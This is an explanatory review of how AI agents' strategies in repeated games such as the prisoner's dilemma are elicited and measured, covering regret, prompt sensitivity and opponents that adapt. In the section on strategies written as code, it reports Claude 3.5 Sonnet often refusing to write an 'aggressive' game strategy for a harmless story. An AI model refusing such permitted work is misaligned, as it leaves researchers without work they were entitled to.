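# Measuring whether an AI's strategy remains successful as opponents adapt over many rounds

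## Repeated games and three ways in which opponents adapt

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Computer scientists use it to test artificial agents that interact, for instance by bidding in the same auction or drawing on the same resource. A test usually pairs the agent with a set of opponents and reports its average score against them. A strategy that does well in the test may do badly later if opponents learn to counter it, start copying it, or switch to a strategy that earns more. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) criticized developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon be interacting with each other.

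### Games, payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

A *game* consists of players, the actions open to each, and a rule that gives each player a numerical *payoff* for every combination of actions. In a *zero-sum game*, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a *general-sum game*, the payoffs need not cancel, so all the players can gain or all can lose. For example, a buyer and a seller who agree on a deal both gain, although each would have preferred a different price. "Opponent" is slightly misleading in such a game, and the term *co-player* covers any other agent in it, whether its interests are opposed or partly shared.

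The best-known general-sum game is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in succession. The story about prisoners came later. Two players choose at the same moment, each without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that most later work has used, the row player receives:

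| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

If the co-player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the co-player defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, yet two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Game theorists use the term *social dilemma* for a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so.

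A *best response* is a choice that earns a player the most, given what the others choose. Players are at a *Nash equilibrium* when each player's choice is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which leaves both players worse off than if both had cooperated.

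### What repetition changes

A *strategy* is a rule that gives a player's action for every history of play it may face. In a single round there is no history, so a strategy is just an action. If two players each have two actions, a player in a two-round match must choose its first move and its reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the first round. Those five decisions allow 2⁵ = 32 deterministic strategies. A three-round match has 21 decision points and about two million deterministic strategies. An observer who sees only the opening move can rule out half of them.

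Three simple strategies recur throughout the literature:

- *Always cooperate* (ALLC) cooperates in every round.
- *Always defect* (ALLD) defects in every round.
- *Tit-for-tat* (TFT) cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the co-player's previous move.

Always cooperate (ALLC) and tit-for-tat (TFT) make the same choice in any one-shot test, and they continue to behave identically as long as the co-player cooperates. They differ only after the co-player defects, when ALLC keeps cooperating and TFT defects in the next round. In a repeated game, a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other player's earlier moves, and a one-shot test cannot show whether it will.

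*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language model checkpoints (saved versions of a model from successive stages of its training) in seven social dilemmas. Each checkpoint made isolated decisions and also played 200-round matches against copies of itself. Some checkpoints had learned from demonstrations, and others had gone through a further stage of training on preferences or rewards. The difference in cooperation between these two groups changed between the isolated decisions and the repeated play. The effect of training also changed when the models could see more of the past. Showing forty earlier rounds instead of two, at the same payoffs, lowered average cooperation by about 8 percentage points after training on demonstrations, about 11 after the further stage, and about 1 for models with neither. Because each checkpoint played against copies of itself, these figures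 describe how pairs behave and do not isolate how any one checkpoint would treat a different co-player.

The length of a match also matters, as does whether the players know it. If both know that round ten is the last, neither can retaliate after it, so both should defect in that round. Since nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, they should defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*. People rarely play this way in long matches, and language models mostly do not either. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, told five models that a match would last exactly ten rounds. Four of them cooperated to the end. The fifth, GPT-5, defected only in the last round, where defecting is optimal whatever one believes about the co-player.

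Most researchers avoid a foreseeable last round by giving each round a fixed probability of being followed by another. When that probability is higher, a player has more to lose by provoking retaliation, and game theorists call this a longer *shadow of the future*. Some sources, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give the probability that play continues. Others give the probability that it stops, so the 0.1 in Pal and colleagues' paper corresponds to a continuation probability of 0.9.

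### A table of expected totals

With a 0.9 chance of another round after each one, a match lasts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds on average. The row player's expected totals over a whole match are:

| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **ALLD** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **TFT** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Most entries are ten times a single payoff. The exceptions are the two that pair ALLD with TFT. TFT opens by cooperating, so ALLD gets 5 in the first round and TFT gets 0. From the second round on, TFT copies the defection, both players defect, and each gets 1 per round. The first round always happens, and the expected number of rounds after it is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. ALLD's expected total is therefore 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, and TFT's is 0 + 9 × 1 = 9.

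The highest payoff in each column shows the best response among the three strategies. ALLD is the best response to both ALLC and ALLD. Against TFT, however, ALLD earns less than half as much as cooperating, and ALLC and TFT tie at 30. Two TFT players are therefore at a Nash equilibrium, and so are two ALLD players. The TFT pair remains at equilibrium even when a player may choose any strategy. A tempting alternative is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which collects 5 every other round, but at this continuation probability it earns about 26.3 against TFT, less than the 30 from cooperating.

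However, being part of an equilibrium is a fairly weak reason to favor a strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the folk theorem implies that the repeated game has equilibria with any frequency of mutual cooperation, from never to always.

The payoffs also depend heavily on the probability that the game continues. If it falls to 0.25, ALLD earns about 5.3 against TFT, while TFT earns only 4 against itself, so defection pays. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which Google's Gemini defected unconditionally when each round had a 75% chance of being the last, as these payoffs would favor. OpenAI's model became more forgiving when the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%. The paper treats this as defying game theory. The direction of the change is certainly odd, but cooperation is still defensible at a 25% chance of ending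 because, with the payoffs above, steady cooperation earns 12 against TFT and steady defection earns 8.

These strategies are still the usual test opponents. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a language-model agent plays ten rounds at the same payoffs against TFT, ALLC, ALLD and a player that moves at random. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, but its result depends on which opponents are included. The classic example is Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments, held around 1980, in which TFT earned the most points both times. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) returned to the scores from the first tournament and kept only the eight programs that were never the first to defect. TFT tied for last place among them. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*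 summarises a much larger simulation, which ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments. Strategies that had excelled in Axelrod's setting often failed against this wider variety of opponents.

### How opponents adapt

In those tournaments, the set of competing strategies stayed fixed during scoring, but elsewhere it changes, and it can do so in three quite different ways.

**During a match.** A co-player changes its play from round to round in response to what has happened, usually to raise its own total in that match. TFT does this in a rudimentary way. A more capable co-player works out what sort of agent it is facing and shifts to a best response. Language models can adapt without any change to their weights, because the prompt contains the record of the match, which affects their next move (*in-context learning*). The agent under test may adapt as well. A strategy specifies how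 to play after every possible history, so a test of the agent's strategy includes these adaptations.

Opponents adapt **between matches** when a developer or training algorithm retrains or rewrites them to score well against one particular target. This takes many matches, so it is slower than adaptation within a match, though editing a prompt is much faster than retraining a network. The target must stay frozen in the meantime, meaning that nobody updates its weights or instructions, but it may still react during play.

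*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) combines both processes. The researchers first trained an agent on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against randomly drawn simple strategies, without telling it which one it faced. The agent learned to identify its co-player and switch to a best response within the match. The researchers then froze its weights, which left it able to adapt within a match, and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort the first, steering it into cooperating on terms that favoured the new agent. It did this by exploiting the first agent's ability to adapt, which had worked well against opponents with fixed rules. Both agents were small networks trained on the game itself. The researchers expect their account to carry over to large language models, which also learn in context, but this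 experiment did not test that.

Freezing the target also solves a measurement problem. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* that when everyone revises at once, a real improvement can look like a failure because the opponents have also become stronger. They studied language-model agents that follow strategy rules written in a prompt, and another model edits those rules between generations. To test an edit, they play the old and proposed rules against the same archived opponents, with the same random draws, and accept the edit only if the gain passes a threshold. In simulated auctions, this kept the agents close to equilibrium bidding over 15 generations, while agents in a baseline that allowed freer revision drifted away from it.

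**Across a population.** The mix of strategies in use can shift towards more successful ones even if no individual agent learns anything. For AI systems, Hammond and colleagues point to developers, consumers and regulators, whose choices determine which models people use, copy or ban. The faster those choices respond to results, the faster the mix shifts. Nobody needs to be targeting the agent under test or pursuing a common goal. In the simplest mathematical models, the agent keeps its strategy throughout while the number of others using it changes.

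Most mathematical models of this process assume that individuals copy more successful neighbours, which may be too simple. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites behavioural experiments in which imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices, and notes that people can often see what others do without seeing what they earn. Companies choosing an AI model are probably in a similar position, since they may find it easier to learn which model a competitor uses than how much the competitor has gained from it.

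### What lasting success can mean

A strategy might count as successful if it keeps earning what it earned before its opponents adapted, regardless of what the other players earn. This is success as *keeping one's payoff*. Regret measures it for play within a match, and exploitability measures it against an opponent built to do well against the strategy.

A different demand is *staying ahead of rivals*, which researchers measure with Elo ratings and newer ratings based on game equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game the two demands hardly differ, because one player can gain only what the other loses. In a social dilemma they can conflict. ALLD beats TFT 14 to 9, but two TFT players, who never get ahead of each other, score 30 each. TFT cannot outscore any co-player within a match, because it never defects more often than the co-player has. When Rapoport and colleagues re-ranked Axelrod's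 first tournament by matches won, TFT fell from first of the 15 programs to last, with no wins. The program with the most wins, twelve, had come eleventh on points. Across all the programs, the two rankings were essentially uncorrelated.

A strategy can also succeed by not being replaced, which is measured by evolutionary stability. High scores do not guarantee stability, because users may still switch to a strategy that scores higher, or drift to one that scores the same, as ALLC does among TFT players. Stability does not require high scores either. In a population where everyone plays ALLD, each player scores 10 points a match, a third of what mutual cooperation would bring, but a lone newcomer playing TFT scores only 9.

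## How a language model's strategy is elicited

Regret, exploitability and the other measures all require a definite strategy. Tit-for-tat is one, since its rule fits in one sentence and covers every history, but nobody has written down such a rule for a language model. The model takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next word, so its move in a game depends on everything in that text and on how the surrounding software picks a word.

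The strategy therefore belongs to the whole set-up: the model version, the prompt, the record of past play, any tools and the sampling settings. Changing any of these can change the strategy. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), for example, the prompt has a blank where the researchers enter the number of past rounds that the model sees. An agent that can run code could count its co-player's moves and find patterns it would otherwise miss. The main sampling setting is the *temperature*, which controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely word. The handling of garbled replies also matters. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) asked again up to twice when they could not read a reply, and recorded a defection if that failed.

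### Recording live play

The most direct method is to let the model play and record its moves. After each round, the researchers add the result to the prompt and ask for the next move. This tests the model roughly as it would run in practice. The opponent can be another model or a simple program. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used fixed programs so that every model faced the same opponents. Because a model's moves can vary between runs, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) repeated each pairing with 20 random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws).

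Playing one match shows only a small part of a model's strategy. A ten-round match has 349,525 decision points, and playing it once visits ten of them. When Pal and colleagues paired their five models for "at least" ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round, so those matches contain no evidence about what any model does after a defection.

A co-player that occasionally defects reveals more about a model's strategy. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4 as defecting permanently after its co-player defects once. But this behavior also depends on the prompt. In the experiments that Pal and colleagues review, GPT-4 would resume cooperating once the researchers mentioned that the other player could make mistakes.

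Some researchers try to infer the rule from the moves. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used classifiers trained on noisy play by ALLC, ALLD, TFT and *win-stay, lose-shift* (WSLS), which repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after a 0 or 1. Han and colleagues tried something similar on 20,000 records of ten moves each. Most of the records matched none of the four rules cleanly, and about 95% of the TFT labels were best guesses about play that fitted no rule. Han and colleagues take a label to mean that the play resembles a rule, which seems right for matches this short.

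### Asking about every recent history

Pal and colleagues dispensed with the match. They described the previous round to the model, asked for its next move, and did this for each of the four possible outcomes as well as for the opening round. A strategy that looks back only one round is called a *memory-one strategy*, and five probabilities of cooperating define it completely. TFT, for example, is (1; 1, 0, 1, 0): cooperate at the start and after mutual cooperation, defect after being exploited, cooperate after exploiting the co-player, and defect after mutual defection. ("Exploited" here means having cooperated while the other player defected.)

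The researchers labelled the moves L and R in the prompt and avoided the usual prisoner's dilemma vocabulary, but they kept the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. They asked each question 50 times. The table shows how many times each model cooperated.

| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Was exploited | Exploited other | Both defected | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
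| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | WSLS |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | GRIM |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous TFT |

*Forgiver* defects only after being exploited, so it retaliates for one round at a time. *GRIM* cooperates until someone defects and never cooperates again. *Generous TFT* plays TFT but has some chance of overlooking a defection. The researchers chose settings meant to make the answers nearly deterministic, including a temperature of zero for every model except GPT-5, but Gemini's answers still split 21 to 29 after mutual defection.

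The method requires 250 questions for each combination of model and prompt. The five resulting probabilities are enough to calculate exactly how the strategy would perform against any opponent, including ones it has never played against.

### Partners, rivals and the Nash test

A strategy passes the Nash test if no opponent can earn more against it than a copy of it would. A *partner* is a strategy that passes this test and cooperates fully with a copy of itself. A *rival* is a strategy that never earns less than any opponent it plays. ALLD is a rival, and GRIM is both a partner and a rival if the match never ends. To check a memory-one strategy, it is enough to test it against the 32 deterministic memory-one opponents.

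All five inferred strategies were partner strategies in an endless match. When Pal and colleagues gave the match a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only the strategies inferred for GPT-4o and Llama were still Nash equilibria.

Claude's strategy, Forgiver, shows how this can happen. A player that always defects against Forgiver collects 5 points, then 1 while Forgiver retaliates, then 5 again. In an endless match, this averages exactly 3 points a round, the same as steady cooperation. If the match may stop, earlier rounds count for slightly more, which helps the defector because its sequence starts with a 5. With a 1% chance of stopping after each round, it can expect about 301 points per match, against 300 for cooperating. GPT-5's strategy has the same weakness. A constant defector averages only about 2.7 points a round against Llama's inferred strategy, and barely more than 1 against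 GRIM.

The loss of equilibrium status at 1% is real but very small. Of a million randomly generated memory-one opponents, about 2% earned more against Claude's strategy than a copy of that strategy would, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5's strategy and fewer than 0.01% for Gemini's. The loss matters more in short matches. Claude kept to Forgiver even when the prompt gave a 50% stopping chance, where a constant defector would average 7.3 points per match and a cooperator 6.

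A bigger worry is that, in these tests, 50 cooperative answers out of 50 count as certain cooperation. The 95% interval for the cooperation rate runs from 93% to 100%, so GPT-4o might cooperate only 99% of the time after mutual cooperation. Two copies playing GRIM would then fall into permanent defection after about 50 rounds on average, and the strategy would no longer be a partner.

The answers also depend on how much history the question includes. Claude always cooperated after mutual cooperation when shown one past round, but when shown two, it never did so if it had been exploited in the round before the mutual cooperation. With two rounds shown, the strategies of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were still partners in a practically endless match, but those of Gemini and Llama failed the Nash test. Small changes of wording also affected the answers. When the question specified that the past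 round was the first and the present one the second, Gemini's cooperation after mutual defection fell from 21 in 50 to 4 in 50, and Llama's rose from 28 in 50 to all 50.

Asking about longer histories soon becomes impractical, since two rounds of memory take 21 questions, three take 85, and the number roughly quadruples with each further round. But questions about only the last round or two cannot reveal behaviour that appears only over long stretches. In an earlier experiment that Pal and colleagues describe, Llama 2 faced an opponent that always defected for 100 rounds and began cooperating unconditionally after round 50.

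### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt and asked all the questions again. With "Try to get more points than the other agent", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o never cooperated in any of the five situations, and GPT-5 almost never did. Llama switched to something close to GRIM. When instructed to exploit the other agent, all five models defected, though GPT-5 and Llama did so less consistently in the opening round. With "Be a saint", every model except Llama cooperated unconditionally.

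A reader of the instructions would at least expect those changes. The effect of adding "Maximize your own number of points" is more troubling, because the original prompt already included the statement that the final reward was the total number of points. The sentence added almost no information, yet Claude switched to ALLD, and Gemini and GPT-4o came close to it. All three also did worse at the task. When the researchers played the five resulting strategies against one another and against copies of themselves, these three each totalled 6.8 points per round over five pairings, while Llama, which used GRIM, totalled 9.0. Without the sentence, every model had scored between 14.5 and 15. The Nash test does not detect this drop, since ALLD passes it.

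### Strategies written as code

A different approach is to ask the model for a complete strategy in words and turn that into a program. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each for every style of prompt. GPT-4o then translated them all into Python. The researchers repaired a faulty program by hand if the intended behavior was clear and otherwise requested a new strategy.

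Anyone can read a strategy written as code before using it. The code specifies a move for every history and stays the same until somebody edits it. It also takes very little compute to run, which makes it practical to simulate whole populations. Twenty tournaments among 75 programs, with 1,000 rounds per match, come to more than 55 million rounds without another call to a model.

A program that a model has written may not play as the model itself would. Willis and colleagues chose this method partly because earlier work had found that models played poorly when choosing move by move, and even failed to notice when an opponent was copying them, which is a good reason to expect the model and its program to play differently. GPT-4o's neutral and cooperative programs broadly followed TFT, whereas it gave GRIM in answer to Pal and colleagues' questions, though the prompts were different, so this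 is only suggestive. Testing the code is clearly right if the deployed agent will itself run on code, but otherwise the program is a proxy for how the model would play.

The requested attitude also only loosely determines the strategy. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the exercise with four newer models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "aggressive" strategies cooperated with each other in 41% of rounds, compared with under 1% for GPT-5.4 Mini's. In this version each model wrote its own code, so programming skill may account for some of the difference. Refusals can also distort the sample. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often declined to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academic scientists, so Willis and colleagues moved the story to commercial engineering.

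### Changes that should not matter

While Pal and colleagues added sentences that gave the models an instruction, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* tested changes in presentation. The researchers varied the format of the persona (a short description of the character the model should play), the framing of the game, and the layout of the record of past rounds. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each change produced between two copies of a model, with 30 runs per version.

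| Model | Persona format | Game framing | Memory format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, replacing a plain persona with a descriptive one cut cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. Memory format mattered much less, and only GPT-5.2's difference was statistically significant. Against four fixed programs, the same change of persona shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 percentage points on average, about a third as much as between copies. Each copy reacts to the other's changed behaviour, which can magnify a small initial difference. DeepSeek's cooperation, however, shifted less against a copy of itself than against the programs.

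Han and colleagues tested whether models play differently when every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number. This leaves the game unchanged, just as converting pounds into pence does, so a player that cares only about payoffs should behave identically. They ran 10,000 ten-round games with five models, in five languages, at ten scales from a hundredth to a thousand times the original payoffs. Grok 4.20's cooperation ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5's varied least, by 8 percentage points. A change in scale often raised cooperation in some models and lowered it in others, so averaging across models hides much of the effect.

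Every agent in that experiment also had a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish. Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more under the selfish persona at every scale. This may be because the game was presented as a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police, but the experiment does not establish this.

### Do famous games test memorised answers?

The prisoner's dilemma must be among the most written-about games in any model's training data, so a model could give a textbook answer without working anything out. Renaming the moves is the usual precaution, but it is weak protection against recall. Willis and colleagues disguised the dilemma as, for instance, a trade negotiation, and the models still appeared to recognise it and wrote standard game-theoretic strategies. Models can also favour particular labels whatever the game, which is why *Assessing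 mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) renamed the moves in rock-paper-scissors.

Changing a game's payoffs is a better test than changing its names, because the memorised answer may then be wrong. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tried both. New names hardly affected the stronger models, though Mistral Large became erratic, but new payoffs caused more trouble. When the researchers changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating became the best response to a cooperator, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often failed to take full advantage. When they tripled the stakes for rock against paper in rock-paper-scissors, many models still chose the three moves about equally, although the equilibrium of the altered game is to play scissors 60% of the time and the others 20% each. These results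 suggest a weakness but don't measure it reliably, since each game was repeated only two to five times and no model was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.

Pal and colleagues also varied the payoffs, raising the cost of cooperating in steps while keeping mutual cooperation at 10 points. Claude stuck to Forgiver even at a cost of 9, where a constant defector averages 14 points a round against that strategy. Claude seems to have applied a familiar strategy regardless of the payoffs, but GPT-5 became markedly less forgiving as the cost rose. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* reports that Gemini defected in very short matches, which is also hard to explain by recall alone. Models probably draw on strategies they already know, and they differ in how well they fit their choice to the incentives.

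### How many trials and wordings a claim needs

With fifty trials per question, an estimated probability near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes nearly 400 trials. A researcher needs about 300 trials without a defection to be 95% confident that an agent defects less than 1% of the time after mutual cooperation.

However, repeating one prompt doesn't show how the model would respond to a different one. Claude cooperated 50 times out of 50 after mutual cooperation, but never did so once a single sentence was added to the prompt. After the first 50 or so trials, researchers should probably put most of their effort into new wordings. If a finding holds under ten wordings picked at random from those the agent will meet, up to 26% of all such wordings could still overturn it, at 95% confidence. That falls to about 10%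 with 30 wordings and 5% with 60. In practice, researchers write their own variants instead of sampling them, so the true uncertainty is larger. None of these experiments establishes how many wordings are enough.

The number of prompt wordings needed depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about one deployed agent with a frozen prompt, a single wording is enough, with a few hundred trials at the decisions that matter most. A general claim about "GPT-5's strategy" needs dozens of wordings that vary the persona format, the size of the payoffs and the names of the moves. This is feasible with memory-one questions. Sixty wordings of five questions, with 50 trials of each, take 15,000 calls per model, and Pal and colleagues made about 40,000 calls in total.

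## Opponents that adapt during a match: regret and response to history

An agent that averages 1 point a round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma may have played badly, or it may have faced a co-player that never cooperates, against which 1 point a round is the most any agent could earn. Researchers distinguish these cases by measuring the agent's *regret*, the difference between what it would have earned by playing differently and what it actually earned. Regret depends on how the co-player would have responded to the different play, and the two standard definitions make opposite assumptions about that response.

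### External regret and policy regret

*External regret* holds the co-player's moves fixed. It compares the player's total with that of the single action that would have earned the most against the moves the co-player actually made. If u(a, b) is the player's payoff when it chooses a and the co-player chooses b, and aₜ and bₜ are their actual moves in round t, then:

External regret = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

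Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, objected that this comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of moves while the player secretly makes another. They proposed *policy regret*, which lets the opponent respond to the alternative too:

Policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ(a)) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

Here bₜ(a) is the move the opponent would have made in round t if the player had chosen a in every earlier round. The table applies both definitions to 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, with the usual payoffs.

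| Player | Total earned | Best fixed action against TFT's actual moves | External regret | Best fixed action if TFT responds | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 104 | 104 (defect) | 0 | 300 (cooperate) | 196 |
| ALLC | 300 | 500 (defect) | 200 | 300 (cooperate) | 0 |

After the first round, TFT defects against ALLD every time. Cooperating in those rounds would have earned ALLD nothing, so it has no external regret. But TFT defected only because ALLD did, and steady cooperation would have earned ALLD almost 2 points more per round, which is its policy regret. External regret and policy regret rank the players in opposite orders.

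The problem goes beyond TFT. Defection is always the best fixed action in the prisoner's dilemma, so external regret is a weighted count of a player's own cooperative moves, with 2 points for each round of mutual cooperation and 1 for each round in which the player cooperated and its opponent defected. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues note in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) that if both players drive their external regret per round towards zero, their average play converges to mutual defection.

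External regret is still useful because a player that keeps it low earns at least about what it could guarantee itself against any opponent, which is 1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma. Earning that much is a strong result in a zero-sum game. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that language-model agents often achieved external regret that grew more slowly than the number of rounds, both in prediction tasks and in repeated games. In a social dilemma, however, an agent could also achieve this by always defecting.

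### Why nobody can guarantee low policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no method of play keeps policy regret low against every opponent. Their proof uses an opponent that looks only at the player's first move and punishes one of the possible choices forever. A player that happens to make that choice loses a fixed amount in every later round. Its external regret is zero, because no later move would have helped. GRIM, which defects forever after the other player's first defection, is nearly as unforgiving.

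A guarantee is possible if the opponent's response depends only on the last few moves. The player then holds each action for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory, and gives the block's average payoff to an ordinary learning algorithm. Against TFT, a ten-round block of cooperation averages 2.7 or 3 points a round, depending on the move before it, and a block of defection averages 1 or 1.4, so the algorithm can learn that cooperation scores higher. But learning in blocks is slow. An algorithm whose external regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds has policy regret that grows like the two-thirds power. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants, that is 10,000 points instead of 1,000. Most matches between language models last between ten and a few hundred rounds, so these guarantees are of little practical use there.

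Low policy regret can even require high external regret. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) constructed an environment where the reward depends on the player's recent moves. If the last two moves matched, repeating that move earns ½ and switching earns 1. If they differed, any move earns 0. Always repeating the same move is the best policy, yet a different action would have looked better in every round. They also proved that the conflict disappears when both players use learning algorithms that keep external regret low and change course only gradually. TFT doesn't meet that condition, because its next move depends entirely on its opponent's last move.

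Comparing a player only with fixed actions also sets a low standard. In a ten-round match against TFT, cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 32, while the best fixed action earns 30, so the player's policy regret is −2. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) instead compares the player with the best strategy in a set. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues also let the comparison strategy change during the match, but they show that regret can then stay low only if there are limits on how much the players' moves depend on the past. When the co-player is a known program, a researcher can avoid these difficulties by computing the best response directly.

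### Measuring the response over time

Regret is a single total for a match, so it does not show when the agent went wrong. A plot of payoff by round would show, for example, that ALLD gains against TFT only in the first round, which an average hides.

A researcher can measure how quickly an agent responds by making the co-player switch strategies partway through and counting the rounds until the agent earns what a best response to the new strategy would. To test recovery, the researcher can insert a single defection into a run of mutual cooperation and count the rounds until cooperation resumes. The table shows the results of both tests for three simple strategies.

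| Strategy | Co-player switches from ALLC to ALLD | One mistaken defection between two copies |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | Earns 0 once, then 1 a round | The copies take turns defecting and average 2.5 |
| GRIM | Earns 0 once, then 1 a round | Both defect forever and earn 1 |
| WSLS | Alternates between 0 and 1 | Both defect once, then cooperate again |

None of the three does well on both tests. WSLS changes its move as promptly as the others when the co-player switches, but never settles on the best response, so payoffs are a safer measure than the first change in behavior.

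A harder test uses an opponent that models the agent from its past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that chooses at random wins a third of the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. A win rate clearly below a third suggests that the opponent has found a pattern in the player's moves. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), human players and the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B fell below the equilibrium win rate of one third against the two hardest adaptive bots. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 stayed slightly above it.

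### Language models beside fixed partners

When the co-players follow a fixed sequence of moves, the two kinds of regret coincide and the best response is easy to compute. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used such co-players in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, there is a stated probability that they all lose what they have left. Splitting the target equally takes 20 units from each player, which is worthwhile for the group only if that probability is above one half.

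When six copies of a model played together, four of the five models tested contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and the pool protected nothing. Each model then played with five scripted partners, for 1,000 games in total. The models played the best response in 186 of these games, and in all 186 it was the equal split they already tended to play.

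The next table shows the average units the model contributed per game when its contributions could not help. Its partners either always gave 0, which put the target out of reach, or always gave 4, which reached the target without the model. The model did not know its partners were scripts, so it could reasonably contribute at first to see how they behaved, but it no longer had that reason once the outcome was certain.

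| Model | Partners give 0: whole game | Of which once outcome was certain | Partners give 4: whole game | Of which once outcome was certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 32.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 12.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 0.0 |

Qwen and Grok wasted a large part of their money, perhaps partly through bad arithmetic, since the prompt did not show the running total. Qwen also made the opposite mistake of contributing too little. When its five partners always gave their equal share, it typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the pool at 118, 2 units short of the target. Keeping those 2 units exposed Qwen to a 90% risk of losing everything and cut its expected payoff from 20 to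 2.2.

The paper's title slightly overstates the result. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions, so these models responded to their partners. They barely responded to the risk, which explained at most 5% of the variation. For a player that always chose the best response, risk explained half. The evidence comes from a single game, with ten matches per condition.

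### Generous and extortionate co-players

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models distinguish between opponents that react to them differently. Five small open models played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against generous and extortionate opponents. An extortionate opponent cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player, while keeping most of the gains for itself.

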